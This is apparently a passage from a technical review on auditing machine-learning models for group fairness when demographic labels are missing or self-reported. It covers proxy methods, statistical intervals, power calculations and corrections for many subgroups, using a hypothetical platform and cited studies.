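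With very few labels, it may be better to correct a simple proxy than to train a new one. Awasthi and colleagues tried this on 2,883 English and German footballers from a video game's database. A model predicted whether each player earned more than the median wage, and a proxy predicted his nationality from his name. The researchers used labels for randomly chosen players to estimate how often the proxy was wrong about each nationality, and how much those errors had shrunk the measured gap in true positive rates. With 100 labels, the corrected gap was wrong by 5.4 percentage points on average, compared with 8.4 using the labels alone and 8.3 using the uncorrected proxy. The true gap averaged 14 points.

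The correction assumes that the proxy's errors are unrelated to the model's decision among people with the same group and true outcome. That was plausible for the footballers, because the wage model used only age and playing ability. When Awasthi and colleagues repeated the test on census records, where the assumption was clearly false, the uncorrected proxy was the most accurate of the three. They then got better results by asking for labels from the people whose proxy predictions were most uncertain. An auditor can't choose who volunteers, but could use the same idea to decide whom to approach in a follow-up.

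### Ranges instead of a single figure

Kallus and colleagues study what an auditor can establish when one dataset has the decisions, another has the group labels, and the two share only the proxy information. They prove that the data are usually consistent with many different gaps between groups, and they calculate the narrowest range that contains them all.

On the invented platform, all 34,000 selected users in the north could belong to group 2, or none of them could. In the south, the selected users could include all 80,000 members of group 2 or none. Group 2 therefore has between 0 and 114,000 selected members, and the gap lies between 29 points in favour of group 1 and 43 points in favour of group 2. Without the districts, the gap could be as large as 96 points in favour of group 2, given the same log and group sizes. The proxy narrows the range considerably, but not enough to show which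 group the model favours.

These bounds need no labels from the platform's users, so self-selection cannot affect them. But they require that a given surname and address imply the same group probabilities in both datasets. If the second dataset is the census, the platform's users in each neighbourhood must have the same racial mix as the neighbourhood's residents, which may be far from true for a professional networking site.

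*Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features* (Elzayn, Black and colleagues) uses a small set of labels to narrow the range. The method combines the weighted gap with the slope of a straight line that predicts the decision from the probability of belonging to group 1. On the platform, this probability is 40% in the north and 90% in the south, and the selection rate rises from 17% in the north to 24.5% in the south. That is an increase of 7.5 points over half the probability scale, so the slope is 15 points over the whole scale.

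Let A be 1 for members of group 1 and 0 for members of group 2, and let p be the proxy's probability that A is 1. In large samples,

weighted gap = true gap − E[Cov(Ŷ, A ∣ p)] ÷ Var(A),

slope = true gap + E[Cov(Ŷ, p ∣ A)] ÷ Var(p).

If both average covariances are positive, the true gap lies between the two estimates. The covariance in the first equation is positive if, among people with the same probability, group 1 is selected more often than group 2. The covariance in the second is positive if, within each group, people with a higher probability of belonging to group 1 are selected more often. Both covariances are positive on the platform, and the true gap of 7.5 points lies between the estimates of 3.75 and 15. If both are negative, the true gap still lies between the estimates, but the estimate that was the lower bound becomes the upper bound, and the other becomes the lower bound.

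The method fails if the signs differ, so the auditor uses the labels to check them. Under the second lending policy in Chen and colleagues' example, the disadvantaged group does better within each neighbourhood, but both groups do better in the rich neighbourhood. The weighted gap is then 18 points and the slope is an impossible 115, and both exceed the true gap of 10.

Elzayn and colleagues tested the method on a model that predicted whether people in six southern US states would vote. In each state they took 150,000 voters whose race was on record and hid it for all but 1,500 of them, chosen at random. The bounds always contained the true gap, allowing for sampling error, and nearly always showed its direction. They were on average 3.8 times narrower than those of Kallus and colleagues, which ran from about −50 to 50 points. In a test on 1,226 criminal defendants, half of them with labels,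 the bounds were 1.7 times narrower. The theory assumes that the labelled people come from the same population as everyone else, so they must in effect be a random sample.

### Counting a group without classifying its members

An auditor needs to know how many members of each group the model selected, but not who they are. Fabris, Esuli and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes*, therefore use quantification, a branch of machine learning that estimates what share of a set belongs to a category. They split the labelled people into selected and unselected, and train a separate estimator on each part. The estimators are then used to estimate each group's share of all selected users and of all unselected users. Each group's selection rate can be calculated from these shares and the numbers of people selected and unselected.

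One of the simplest versions corrects a count for known errors. Suppose that a proxy assigns a fraction h of group 2's members to group 2 and wrongly assigns a fraction k of group 1's members to it. The apparent share of group 2 is then h × (true share) + k × (1 − true share), and solving for the true share gives

true share = (apparent share − k) ÷ (h − k).

The auditor estimates h and k from the labels. In a more elaborate version, the auditor starts with each person's probability of membership, adds up the probabilities to estimate the group's share, and adjusts each probability to fit that share. The auditor repeats the last two steps until the share stops changing.

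Fabris and colleagues tested these methods on census income records, criminal defendants and the credit card customers of a Taiwanese bank. In one test, they imitated uneven response rates by varying a group's share of the selected or unselected people in the labelled sample from 10% to 90%. In another, the labelled sample was random. The table gives the average error in the estimated gap, in percentage points.

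| Method | Skewed labels: census / defendants / customers | Random labels: census / defendants / customers |
|---|---|---|
| Copy each group's share from the labelled sample | 29.5 / 27.5 / 21.0 | 1.3 / 2.9 / 1.6 |
| Assign everyone to the likelier group | 23.0 / 49.8 / 42.9 | 12.0 / 35.3 / 17.7 |
| Add up probabilities (equivalent to weighting) | 21.3 / 26.4 / 20.4 | 1.2 / 3.0 / 1.6 |
| Repeatedly adjusted probabilities | 8.1 / 16.0 / 17.1 | 2.5 / 13.5 / 5.3 |

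Repeated adjustment was the best method when the labels were skewed, but it was much less accurate than simple weighting when they were random. Even at its best, its average error was too large for most audits. But few voluntary samples are as skewed as those in this test, where a group's share was 10% or 90% regardless of its true size. With a milder skew, the simpler methods would lose less accuracy.

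Quantification does not need random labels, but it does need a particular kind of self-selection. Disclosure may depend on a person's group and on the decision, as long as it does not also depend on the proxy information:

P(R = 1 ∣ A, Ŷ, Z) = P(R = 1 ∣ A, Ŷ).

Weighting the disclosers requires almost the opposite assumption from quantification. Disclosure may depend on a person's address, but among people with the same records it must not depend on their group. An auditor could therefore use quantification in some cases where labels are missing not at random.

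### Using predictions to reduce sampling error

Other methods treat the labels as the standard and use predictions only to make the result more precise. The best known is prediction-powered inference, a general technique from 2023 for combining a few true labels with many machine predictions. It averages the predictions over everyone and then adds their average error among the labelled people:

estimate = average prediction for all users + average of (true label − prediction) among labelled users.

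The audit needs two such averages for each group, one for the group's share of all users and one for the share of all users who are in the group and selected. Dividing the second by the first gives the group's selection rate. As in doubly robust estimation, poor predictions do not bias the result in large samples. Good predictions leave only small errors to average, which reduces the sampling error. In the running example, where the model selects 20% of everyone, using the two districts alone as the proxy would cut the variance of group 2's estimated selection rate by about 40%.

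This holds only if the labels come from a random sample. With voluntary labels, the auditor would have to weight the errors using estimated disclosure probabilities. The formula then becomes the doubly robust estimator, which again requires assuming that labels are missing at random.

Gao and Gronsbell's method, Infairness, also uses predictions, but it fills in missing outcomes instead of missing demographic labels. For each group, it fits a regression that predicts the true outcome from the model's score and other characteristics. It then applies the regression to patients without outcome labels and computes the error rates from the predicted outcomes.

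They used it to audit a model that identifies depression from hospital discharge summaries. Reviewers had labelled 416 patients by reading their charts, and another 26,925 patients had no outcome label. The method reduced the variance of the estimated gaps by up to 64%, about as much as labelling 2.75 times as many patients would. They estimated that the model was 9.0 points more accurate for non-White than for White patients, with a 95% interval from 0.5 to 17.4. Using only the labelled patients, the estimate was 8.5 points, with an interval from −0.6 to 17.6. Because that interval includes zero, an auditor relying on those patients alone might have missed the gap.

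Gao and Gronsbell always include the model's score and decision in their regression, which keeps the estimated gaps correct in large samples even if the regression is otherwise wrong. An auditor who uses a regression to predict missing group labels should include the decision for a similar reason. The method could also fill in missing outcomes among disclosers, if the organisation picks at random which of them to check. But the 64% reduction was found with randomly chosen labels, and it is a reduction in sampling error, not selection bias.

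### Correcting a proxy with labels from volunteers

Most of these methods use labels to correct a proxy, so errors in the labels can carry over to the result. The table shows how much this affects several methods if, as before, 9% of selected members of group 2 disclose and 6% of everyone else does. It covers the fair model of the running example, which selects 20% of each group in each district, and the unfair model above. The calculations leave out sampling error and assume that the census shares are correct for the platform's users.

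| Method | Fair model (true gap 0) | Unfair model (true gap 7.5 for group 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosers alone | 7.3 for group 2 | 1.0 for group 1 |
| Census proxy with weighting, no labels | 0 | 3.75 for group 1 |
| Proxy trained on disclosers, including the decision | 5.1 for group 2 | 2.4 for group 1 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 5.6 for group 2 | 2.2 for group 1 |
| Quantification with corrected counts | 0 | 7.5 for group 1 |

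Adding the disclosers' labels to the census proxy makes its estimates worse for both models. For the fair model, the proxy alone correctly shows no gap. But group 2 makes up 69% of the selected northerners who disclosed, compared with 60% of all selected northerners, and a proxy trained on the disclosers applies this excess to all 40,000. The resulting estimate appears to be based on a million users but still includes most of the false 7.3-point gap.

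Self-selection affects the bounds of Elzayn and colleagues less, because they use the labels only to check two signs, but it can still reverse a sign. Under the unfair model, group 2 is selected 5 points less often than group 1 in each district, but among the disclosers group 2 appears to be selected slightly more often. The auditor would conclude that the weighted gap and the slope are both too high and that the true gap is below 3.75 points, when it is actually 7.5 points.

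Self-selection can make a sound proxy look wrong. Suppose group 2 discloses at half the rate of group 1. This does not bias the selection rates, but only 43% of the people who disclose in the north belong to group 2, so the census figure of 60% looks far too high. An auditor who recalibrated the proxy to match the disclosers would replace the correct 60% with 43%.

Quantification finds the right gap in both columns, which no reweighting of the disclosers could do. It relies on where each group's selected disclosers live rather than on group 2's share of them, which the professional association's campaign has inflated. Under the fair model, 60% of group 2's selected disclosers live in the north, compared with 10% of group 1's. Since 20% of all selected users live there, group 2's share of the selected must be (20 − 10) ÷ (60 − 10), or 20%. The same calculation for unselected users also gives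 20%, so the gap is zero.

That result depends on the association's campaign working equally well in both districts. If it reached only northerners, 69% of group 2's selected disclosers would live in the north. The auditor would then estimate group 2's share of the selected at 17% and report a gap of 3.2 points in favour of group 1. Using the disclosers alone, the auditor would find a gap of 4.5 points in favour of group 2. The tests by Fabris and colleagues don't show how common such failures are, because they varied only the size of each group in the sample and drew its members at random.

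An auditor can check for this problem by repeating the calculation with a different proxy. A local campaign would distort an estimate based on addresses but perhaps not one based on surnames, so a disagreement between the two estimates is a warning sign. The proxy must also separate the groups reasonably well. If h and k differ by only 5 points, a one-point error in the apparent share becomes a 20-point error in the result.

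Each method in the table relies on an assumption that may not hold. The census proxy assumes equal treatment within districts, the methods that learn from the disclosers assume that labels are missing at random, and quantification assumes that disclosers have the same geographic distribution as the rest of their group. If the three approaches give similar gaps, the result is more credible, because different kinds of error would have to coincide. If they disagree, collecting labels from a small random follow-up sample is more useful than improving the proxy, because it provides the random labels that some of the methods need.

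### Guessing what people chose not to state

Some people leave the question blank because they do not want the organisation to know the answer. Estimating it from their name and address arguably overrides that choice. Zhu and colleagues describe growing concern about inferring sensitive information without consent. Fabris and colleagues prefer self-reported labels because assigning someone an identity can itself be harmful, and because proxies may reinforce stereotypes by treating a trait as a sign of group membership. Awasthi and colleagues give misgendering as an example of such harm, and warn that a tool built for an internal audit may later serve other purposes.

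The usual reply is that the audit reports only group totals and never acts on a guess about an individual. Quantification strengthens this reply because it can work from counts. In the example with two districts, the auditor needs only the number of selected and unselected users in each district and a summary of the disclosers' answers, so no file has to contain a guess about a particular person. Fabris and colleagues report that two of their methods estimated gaps precisely but were poor at identifying individuals' groups.

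Zhu and colleagues recommend deliberately inaccurate proxies. Their method combines three weak proxies and estimates each one's error rates from how often they agree, without any true labels. On data about defendants, it worked with proxies that were only 69% accurate. The proxies' errors must be independent within each group, which is hard to guarantee if all three rely on the same surname.

These replies address the worry about exposing individuals better than the worry about consent. Someone who selected "prefer not to say" may object to being counted at all, even in a total. The organisation can at least tell users about the estimate when it asks for their group, and let them opt out. Those who opt out would be missing from the estimate, but the auditor would know how many there are.

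The case for a proxy is also weaker for some attributes than for others. American surnames and addresses are good clues to race because of migration and segregation, and the census publishes the figures. Surnames and addresses reveal little about disability or sexual orientation, so a proxy for those would have to rely on behaviour, such as what people read or buy, which is more intrusive and probably less accurate.

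## How many disclosures are needed, and how should uncertainty be stated?

An audit's estimate depends on which users happen to disclose. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) criticises the standard practice of comparing a single figure with a fixed threshold, such as the four-fifths rule, because it ignores this variation. A confidence interval shows how much the estimate could vary. If auditors drew many samples and computed a 95% interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value.

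That holds only if the disclosers are a random sample of their group. The standard intervals described here don't account for selection bias or for any noise the organisation adds to protect privacy. This is why the interval around the false gap in the running example misses the true gap of zero.

### Intervals for a rate, a gap and a ratio

The simplest interval for a group rate p, measured on n people, uses the bell-shaped normal distribution:

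p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n).

With 1,200 labels and a selection rate of 20%, the 95% Wald interval is 20% plus or minus 2.3 points. This interval is unreliable when the sample is small or the rate is close to 0% or 100%. If the model selects 5% of a group and 20 members disclose, there is a 36% chance that it selected none of the 20. The interval then runs from 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty.

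The Wilson interval, which the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927, avoids this. It contains every true rate that would make the observed rate unsurprising. With z = 1.96, its two ends are

(p + z² ÷ 2n ± z × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n + z² ÷ 4n²)) ÷ (1 + z² ÷ n).

For 0 selected out of 20, Wilson's interval runs from 0% to 16%. Its midpoint is roughly the selection rate the auditor would get after adding two selected and two unselected people to the sample. With hundreds of labels and a rate well away from 0% and 100%, the two intervals are nearly identical, so the auditor loses little by using Wilson's throughout.

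For a gap, the errors of the two groups combine:

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) ÷ n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂) ÷ n₂).

The smaller group contributes most of the error, so extra labels from a group that already has plenty barely reduce it. This formula fails in the same situations as the first one. Robert Newcombe's method is safer for small groups because it builds the interval for the gap from the two Wilson intervals. If a large group has a selection rate of 20% and none of the 20 disclosers in another group are selected, the normal formula gives a very narrow interval around 20 points, while Newcombe's interval runs from about 4 to 20 points.

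A ratio cannot fall below zero but has no upper limit, so its errors are lopsided. The usual remedy is to compute the interval for the logarithm of the ratio and convert back. The ends are the ratio multiplied and divided by

exp(1.96 × √((1 − p₁) ÷ (n₁p₁) + (1 − p₂) ÷ (n₂p₂))).

If a group with 1,200 labels has a selection rate of 16% and a comparison group with 58,800 labels has a rate of 20%, the ratio is 0.8 with an interval from 0.70 to 0.91, so the auditor can't tell whether the true ratio is above or below the four-fifths threshold. If the rates are instead 1.6% and 2%, the gap is 0.4 percentage points, plus or minus 0.7. That looks precise, but the ratio is still 0.8 and its interval runs from 0.51 to 1.25. The formula for the ratio's interval is undefined when a group has nobody selected.

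The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by resampling instead of using a formula. The auditor draws a new sample of the same size from the disclosers, with replacement, so that some people appear several times and others not at all. The auditor recomputes the gap, repeats this a few thousand times and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. This works for almost any statistic, including weighted rates if the auditor refits the weights in each round. But if none of a group's 20 disclosers was selected by the model, no resample will contain a selected member of that group, so the bootstrap will miss the uncertainty in that group's selection rate.

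*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a model that uses American census records to predict who has a high income. The table gives the gap between each group's selection rate and everyone else's, in percentage points. The last column uses a Bayesian method, which first assumes that all rates are equally plausible and then updates that assumption with the data.

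| Group | People | Normal | Bootstrap | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Girls under 18 of "other" race | 2 | −20.4 to −19.2 | −20.4 to −19.2 | −19.0 to 48.8 |
| Asian or Pacific Islander men over 65 | 12 | −27.1 to 4.1 | −20.3 to 7.3 | −17.6 to 17.6 |
| White women over 65 | 210 | −18.2 to −12.3 | −17.8 to −11.8 | −17.4 to −11.5 |
| Black people | 1,522 | −13.0 to −9.7 | −13.0 to −9.8 | −12.7 to −9.7 |

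With labels from only two people, the first two methods give estimates of the gap that are supposedly accurate to within about a point. The choice of method no longer matters once a few hundred people disclose their labels.

An interval can also be badly wrong if the auditor counts rows instead of people. Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, reanalysed tests of five commercial speech recognition systems on 4,282 audio clips from only 105 speakers. They found strong evidence that the effects of race and gender were not additive when they treated the clips as independent, but when they averaged each speaker's clips first, the intervals grew substantially and that evidence disappeared. A platform's log may likewise hold dozens of decisions about the same user, in which case the auditor should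 resample users, keeping all of each user's decisions together.

### How quickly the labels run out

Suppose the hypothetical platform wants to audit a group that makes up 2% of its users, such as people with a particular disability. The group has 20,000 members, and 6% of them disclose, which gives 1,200 labels. Suppose also that only 5% of the group have a positive true outcome and that the model selects 70% of those.

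| Measure | Disclosers it uses | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 1,200 | 20.0% | ± 2.3 points |
| False positive rate | 1,140 with Y = 0 | 17.4% | ± 2.2 points |
| Precision | 240 selected | 17.5% | ± 4.8 points |
| True positive rate | 60 with Y = 1 | 70.0% | ± 11.6 points |

The true positive rate is estimated from only 60 people out of a million users and could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 82%. If the platform knows the true outcome for only a random half of the disclosers, that interval widens to about 16 points either way.

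### How many labels does it take to find a gap?

An auditor can calculate the number of labels needed before collecting them. The power of a test is its chance of detecting a gap of a given size if that gap exists. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give formulas for the common fairness measures. For two selection rates and equal numbers of labels, the requirement is

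labels per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ÷ (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives 80% power, a common target.

| Selection rates | Labels needed per group |
|---|---|
| 20% and 30% | 290 |
| 20% and 25% | 1,090 |
| 20% and 22% | 6,500 |
| 20% and 21% | 25,600 |

Halving the gap to be detected roughly quadruples the number of labels needed. To compare true positive rates, the auditor must also divide that number by the share of people with Y = 1. Distinguishing a rate of 70% from one of 75% takes about 1,250 people with a positive outcome in each group, or 25,000 labels per group if only 5% have one. The increase is smaller when positive outcomes are common. For a model that predicts income from American survey data, Singh and colleagues found that auditing true positive rates took about 1.6 times as many samples as auditing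 selection rates.

Auditors can't control how many people volunteer labels, so it is often more useful to calculate the smallest gap the existing labels could reveal than how many labels they would need. If everyone outside the 2% group serves as the comparison, the group's 1,200 labels give 80% power to detect a gap of about 3.3 percentage points in selection rates or about 17 points in true positive rates.

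A low-powered audit also exaggerates the gaps it detects. With 60 people, a measured gap in true positive rates must be at least 11.7 points to be statistically significant. If the true gap is 5 points, every significant result in the right direction will be more than twice the true gap.

When an auditor can choose whom to recruit, as in a follow-up survey, the best split makes each group's number of labels proportional to the standard deviation of its measure. For selection rates of 20% and 25%, this is close to an even split. An auditor who already has tens of thousands of labels from group 1 should spend the whole follow-up budget on group 2.

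### What weighting costs

The survey statistician Leslie Kish proposed a simple formula for the precision that an estimate loses through unequal weights:

effective sample size = (Σwᵢ)² ÷ Σwᵢ².

If all the weights are equal, the effective sample size is the number of labels. In the earlier example, the weights were 8.3 for frequent users and 33.3 for rare users, so group 1's 60,000 labels have an effective sample size of about 38,400, and group 2's 7,800 have one of about 6,500. If rare users disclosed at 1% instead of 3%, their weight would be 100, and group 1 would have 52,000 labels with an effective sample size of only about 14,800. The auditor should calculate the effective sample size separately for each group and, for an error rate, include only the group members in that rate's denominator.

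Kish's formula assumes that the weights are unrelated to the decision. A more exact method computes the variance of the weighted rate directly:

Σwᵢ²(Ŷᵢ − p)² ÷ (Σwᵢ)².

By this measure, group 1's labels in the first case have an effective sample size of about 49,500, because the rare users with large weights nearly all receive the same decision and therefore add less noise than the formula implies.

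Meng's effective sample size instead measures the accuracy lost to selection bias. It was about 30 for group 2 in the running example. Kish's formula cannot account for this loss, because when every discloser has the same weight, it returns the full number of labels, however unrepresentative they are.

An auditor can widen an interval to allow for selection bias by assuming a range for the disclosure ratio. In the running example, the interval for group 2's selection rate runs from 26.5% to 28.0%. If the group's disclosure ratio could be anywhere from 1 to 1.5, the interval runs from 19.4% to 28.0%, which includes the true 20%. The assumption about disclosure adds 7.1 of the wider interval's 8.6 percentage points. Reporting both intervals shows readers how much of the uncertainty more labels could remove.

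### Why "no significant gap" does not show fairness

A test for a gap between groups assumes there is none unless the data would be unlikely under that assumption. With few labels, almost any data are consistent with no gap. Herlihy and colleagues had this problem when they tested a model that predicts which diabetes patients will return to hospital. They detected no differences in false negative rates between groups, but the intervals were so wide that they drew no conclusion about whether the rates were equal.

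*The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) describes the choice of starting hypothesis as a choice about the burden of proof. An "optimist" presumes that the model is fair until the data show otherwise, and a "pessimist" presumes the opposite. In the paper's example, the model must be right about at least 70% of each group. For a group of 50 people, the optimist would fail the model only if it were right about 29 or fewer, and the pessimist would pass it only if it were right about 40 or more. A model that is right about 30 to 39 people would therefore pass under the optimist's rule and fail under the pessimist's. Under the optimist's rule, an organisation can improve its chance of passing by collecting less data.

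In an equivalence test, the auditor first chooses a margin, the largest gap that would be too small to matter, before seeing the results. The null hypothesis is that the true gap is at least as large as this margin in either direction. The auditor runs two one-sided tests, one for each direction, and concludes that the gap is within the margin only if both reject the null. At the 5% level, this is equivalent to checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the margin. Singh and colleagues suggest swapping the null and alternative hypotheses in this way for internal auditors who want to conclude that a model is fair.

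Here are four results on the invented platform, with a margin of 3 points. The small group is the one with 1,200 labels.

| Comparison | Rates | 95% interval for the gap | Significant gap? | 90% interval for the gap | Within the margin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups 1 and 2, selection | 20% and 19% | 0.2 to 1.8 | Yes | 0.3 to 1.7 | Yes |
| Small group and the rest, selection | 20% and 19% | −1.2 to 3.2 | No | −0.9 to 2.9 | Yes |
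| Small group and the rest, selection | 20% and 15% | 3.0 to 7.0 | Yes | 3.3 to 6.7 | No |
| Small group and the rest, true positives | 71% and 70% | −10.7 to 12.7 | No | −8.8 to 10.8 | No |

In the first row, the gap is real but small. In the last row, the auditor has learned very little, although a conventional test would give the same "no significant gap" result as in the second row.

Showing that a gap is small requires many labels. If both groups have a selection rate of 20%, an equivalence test with a margin of 5 percentage points needs about 1,100 labels per group for 80% power. If the true rates are 20% and 22%, it needs about 2,300 per group, because the true gap is closer to the margin.

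### The largest of many gaps

A model can treat women and disabled people acceptably on average and still treat disabled women badly. Looking for such cases multiplies the number of groups to check. Himmelreich and colleagues count 2,592 combinations from three yes-or-no attributes, a three-way gender category, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities. If the invented platform's 60,000 disclosers were spread evenly, each combination would have about 23 people.

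With many small groups, some will look badly treated by chance. Suppose ten groups have 50 labels each and the model selects exactly 20% of every group. Each measured rate has a standard error of 5.7 points. The expected gap between the highest and lowest of the ten rates is about 3.1 standard errors, or 17 points. With 100 groups of 50, it would be about 28 points. An auditor who reports the largest gap, as many do, will therefore find a large one even when the model selects every group at the same rate.

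Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that the same problem affects every common summary of differences between groups, including ratios and average deviations. The problem also distorts comparisons between attributes. If a platform's users fall into 15 age groups and 40 language groups, the model may appear to discriminate more by language only because the language groups are smaller.

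Their remedy is to summarise the differences by the variance of the group rates, because its bias has a simple form:

expected measured variance = true variance + average sampling variance of the group rates.

The auditor can estimate the last term and subtract it. In the example with ten groups, the measured variance averages 0.0032, all of it from sampling, so the corrected figure averages zero.

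To put a bootstrap interval around the corrected figure, the auditor has to subtract roughly twice as much from each resample's estimate, because resampling adds its own chance variation to that of the original sample. Lum and colleagues tested this on simulated data with 5,000 people in 100 groups. The table shows how often a 95% interval contained the true variance.

| Simulated groups | Uncorrected | Corrected once | Corrected twice |
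|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sizes, equal rates | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Unequal sizes, equal rates | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
| Equal sizes, unequal rates | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Unequal sizes, unequal rates | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

They then audited a model that predicts high incomes from census records. The uncorrected intervals indicated that true positive rates differed between racial groups and between age groups. After the double correction, both intervals included zero.

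The variance can hide one group's disadvantage. If one group out of 100 has a selection rate of 0% and the other 99 have 20%, the standard deviation across groups is only about 2 percentage points. The variance also doesn't show which group is worst off.

### Guarantees that cover every group

The auditor has to test each group separately to find out which ones the model treats badly, and each test adds to the chance of a false alarm. Ten independent tests at the 5% level have a 40% chance of producing at least one false alarm. The Bonferroni correction keeps this chance below 5% by dividing the 5% level by the number of tests. With 2,592 groups, the correction makes every confidence interval more than twice as wide.

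Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, use the fact that overlapping groups share people and so have related errors. In each bootstrap resample, they calculate how far every group's result has moved from the original, relative to the error expected for a group of that size, and record the largest movement. The 95th percentile of these maxima sets the margin of error for all groups. In large samples, all the bounds hold simultaneously 95% of the time, so an auditor can pick the worst group after seeing every result and still quote its bound. Very small groups need special treatment because their erratic results would otherwise dominate the maxima, and their bounds are wider.

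One test used 4,000 simulated cases and a model that predicts a range of values meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. The test divided the cases into 1,275 overlapping groups according to the input, which ran from 0 to 5. With 95% confidence, the ranges contained the true value at least 80.2% of the time in every group spanning one unit of input, and at least 83.0% of the time in every group spanning two units.

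This guarantee suits an auditor who wants to certify that a model works well enough for everybody. For raising warnings, Cherian and Candès use a looser guarantee, which limits the expected share of warnings that are false, because they consider a false warning less harmful than a false certificate. They applied it to COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants in the United States will reoffend, using records of 6,781 people in 58 groups defined by race, gender and age. The method flagged groups whose false positive rate was more than 5 percentage points above average, and held the expected share of false warnings to 10%. An auditor with a follow-up budget could use these warnings to decide where to collect more labels.

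### Borrowing information from other groups

Partial pooling reduces the noise by letting groups inform one another. In its simplest form, it moves each group's rate towards the overall rate:

pooled rate = overall rate + τ² ÷ (τ² + σ²) × (group's own rate − overall rate).

Here σ² is the sampling variance of the group's rate, and τ² is the variance of the true rates across groups. Lum and colleagues' corrected variance is an estimate of τ². Suppose the overall selection rate is 20%, true rates have a standard deviation of 5 points across groups, and one group's measured rate is 36%. If the group has 50 labels, its pooled rate is 27%. If it has 1,000, the pooled rate is 35%, because the measured rate is much more reliable.

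More elaborate versions use what the groups have in common. Herlihy and colleagues fit a regression that predicts each group's rate from its race, gender, age and medical history, with a penalty that limits group-specific adjustments unless the data support them. To test it, they calculated nearly exact rates from about 74,000 hospital admissions of diabetes patients, then drew samples of 5,000 and tried to recover those rates for 32 groups. Nearly half of the groups had fewer than 25 patients in the sample, and one, Hispanic women over 80, had six.

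Pooling produced much more accurate estimates than calculating each group's rate separately, especially in the small groups. The intervals contained the true rate about as often as they should and were up to 20% narrower. The simple formula above did about as well as the regression, but it had no standard way to calculate intervals.

Miller, Gatys and colleagues (2021), in *Model-based metrics*, pool at an earlier stage by modelling how the audited system's scores vary with group, true outcome and other characteristics, then calculating the error rates from that model. They also found the largest improvements in small groups, but their intervals were slightly too narrow. When Herlihy and colleagues tried this method on their own task, its intervals missed the true rate far more often than they should have, and its estimates were less accurate than the simple formula's.

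Pooling protects an auditor from false alarms, but it also shrinks real disparities, so it is most likely to mislead when a group really is different. In the example above, pooling would report a true rate of 36% in a group of 50 as 27%, on average, removing more than half of the gap. In the speech recognition data, the systems made the most errors for Black men and the fewest for white women, and pooling moved both groups towards the average.

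A pooling model can also hide harm if it leaves out combinations of characteristics. For example, a regression that simply adds an effect of disability to an effect of gender will miss unfairness that affects only disabled women. When Miller and colleagues simulated scores that depended on combinations of characteristics, a pooling model without combinations did worse than no pooling. They recommend checking how well the pooling model predicts data it has not seen, and using separate estimates if it predicts badly. But a group of six people provides little data for this check.

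Pooled rates are also a poor measure of how much groups differ. In the example, the true rates have a standard deviation of 5 points. Across groups of 50, the standard deviation of the measured rates would be about 7.5 points, which overstates the differences, and that of the pooled rates would be about 3.3, which understates them. Miller and colleagues add that pooling makes the errors in the groups' rates related, which complicates any interval for a gap between groups. An auditor who reports pooled rates should print the separate rates and the number of labels beside them.

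### A test that adapts to the size of the group

Ferrara and colleagues keep the groups separate and change the test instead. They compare each group's selection rate with that of everyone else and count the selected and unselected people on each side. If all four counts are at least 30, they use a test based on the normal distribution. Otherwise they use the Bayesian method from the table of intervals, which draws thousands of plausible values for the four underlying shares and calculates the gap for each draw. They report unfairness if the middle 95% of these gaps excludes zero.

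One study applied the test to COMPAS data and census income records, retraining the audited model on 20 random splits of each dataset. A fixed threshold of 10 points flagged some small groups whose intervals were too wide to support any conclusion, and missed a smaller gap in a large group that the test detected. In some groups, the threshold's result changed with the split while the test's stayed the same. The exact minimum count at which the method switches between its two tests matters little. On the census data, it reported 1,097 violations across all splits with a minimum of 30 and 1,098 with a minimum of 10. With a minimum of 1, it reported 1,159, some of them probably false alarms from using the normal distribution on tiny groups.

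The method also gives the smallest group in which an audit can detect a disadvantage. If a model rejects half of all people, the test detects a disadvantage in a group of ten only if at least nine are rejected. If the model rejects 90%, the group must have at least 35 members, and at that size all of them must be rejected. On the invented platform, which leaves 80% of users unselected, the minimum is about 16 disclosers. With fewer, the test could not detect a disadvantage even if the model never selected anyone from the group.

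The test's false alarm rate applies to each group separately, so an auditor who checks many groups still needs to correct for their number. Without a correction, testing 2,592 fairly treated groups could produce up to about 130 false alarms.

### Checking again and again

A deployed model needs regular audits, and each one is another chance of a false alarm. An auditor who tests a fair model every month at the 5% level, with fresh labels each time, has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. If the auditor instead accumulates labels and retests the whole collection, the risk grows more slowly because the results are correlated, but it still reaches 19% after ten tests and keeps growing as long as testing continues.

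If the number of checks is fixed in advance, the auditor can use a stricter threshold. For ten equally spaced checks on accumulating data, replacing 1.96 with about 2.56 keeps the overall risk of a false alarm at 5%. For monitoring with no planned end, the auditor can use a test that works like a series of bets. The auditor starts with one imaginary dollar. Each time a new pair of labelled users arrives, one from each group, the auditor bets part of the total that the model selects only the user from group 1. If the model selects both groups at the same rate, no betting strategy makes money on average, and the chance of ever reaching 20 dollars is at most 5%. The auditor can therefore check after every pair and raise the alarm at 20 dollars. Detecting a real gap this way usually takes more labels than a single planned test.

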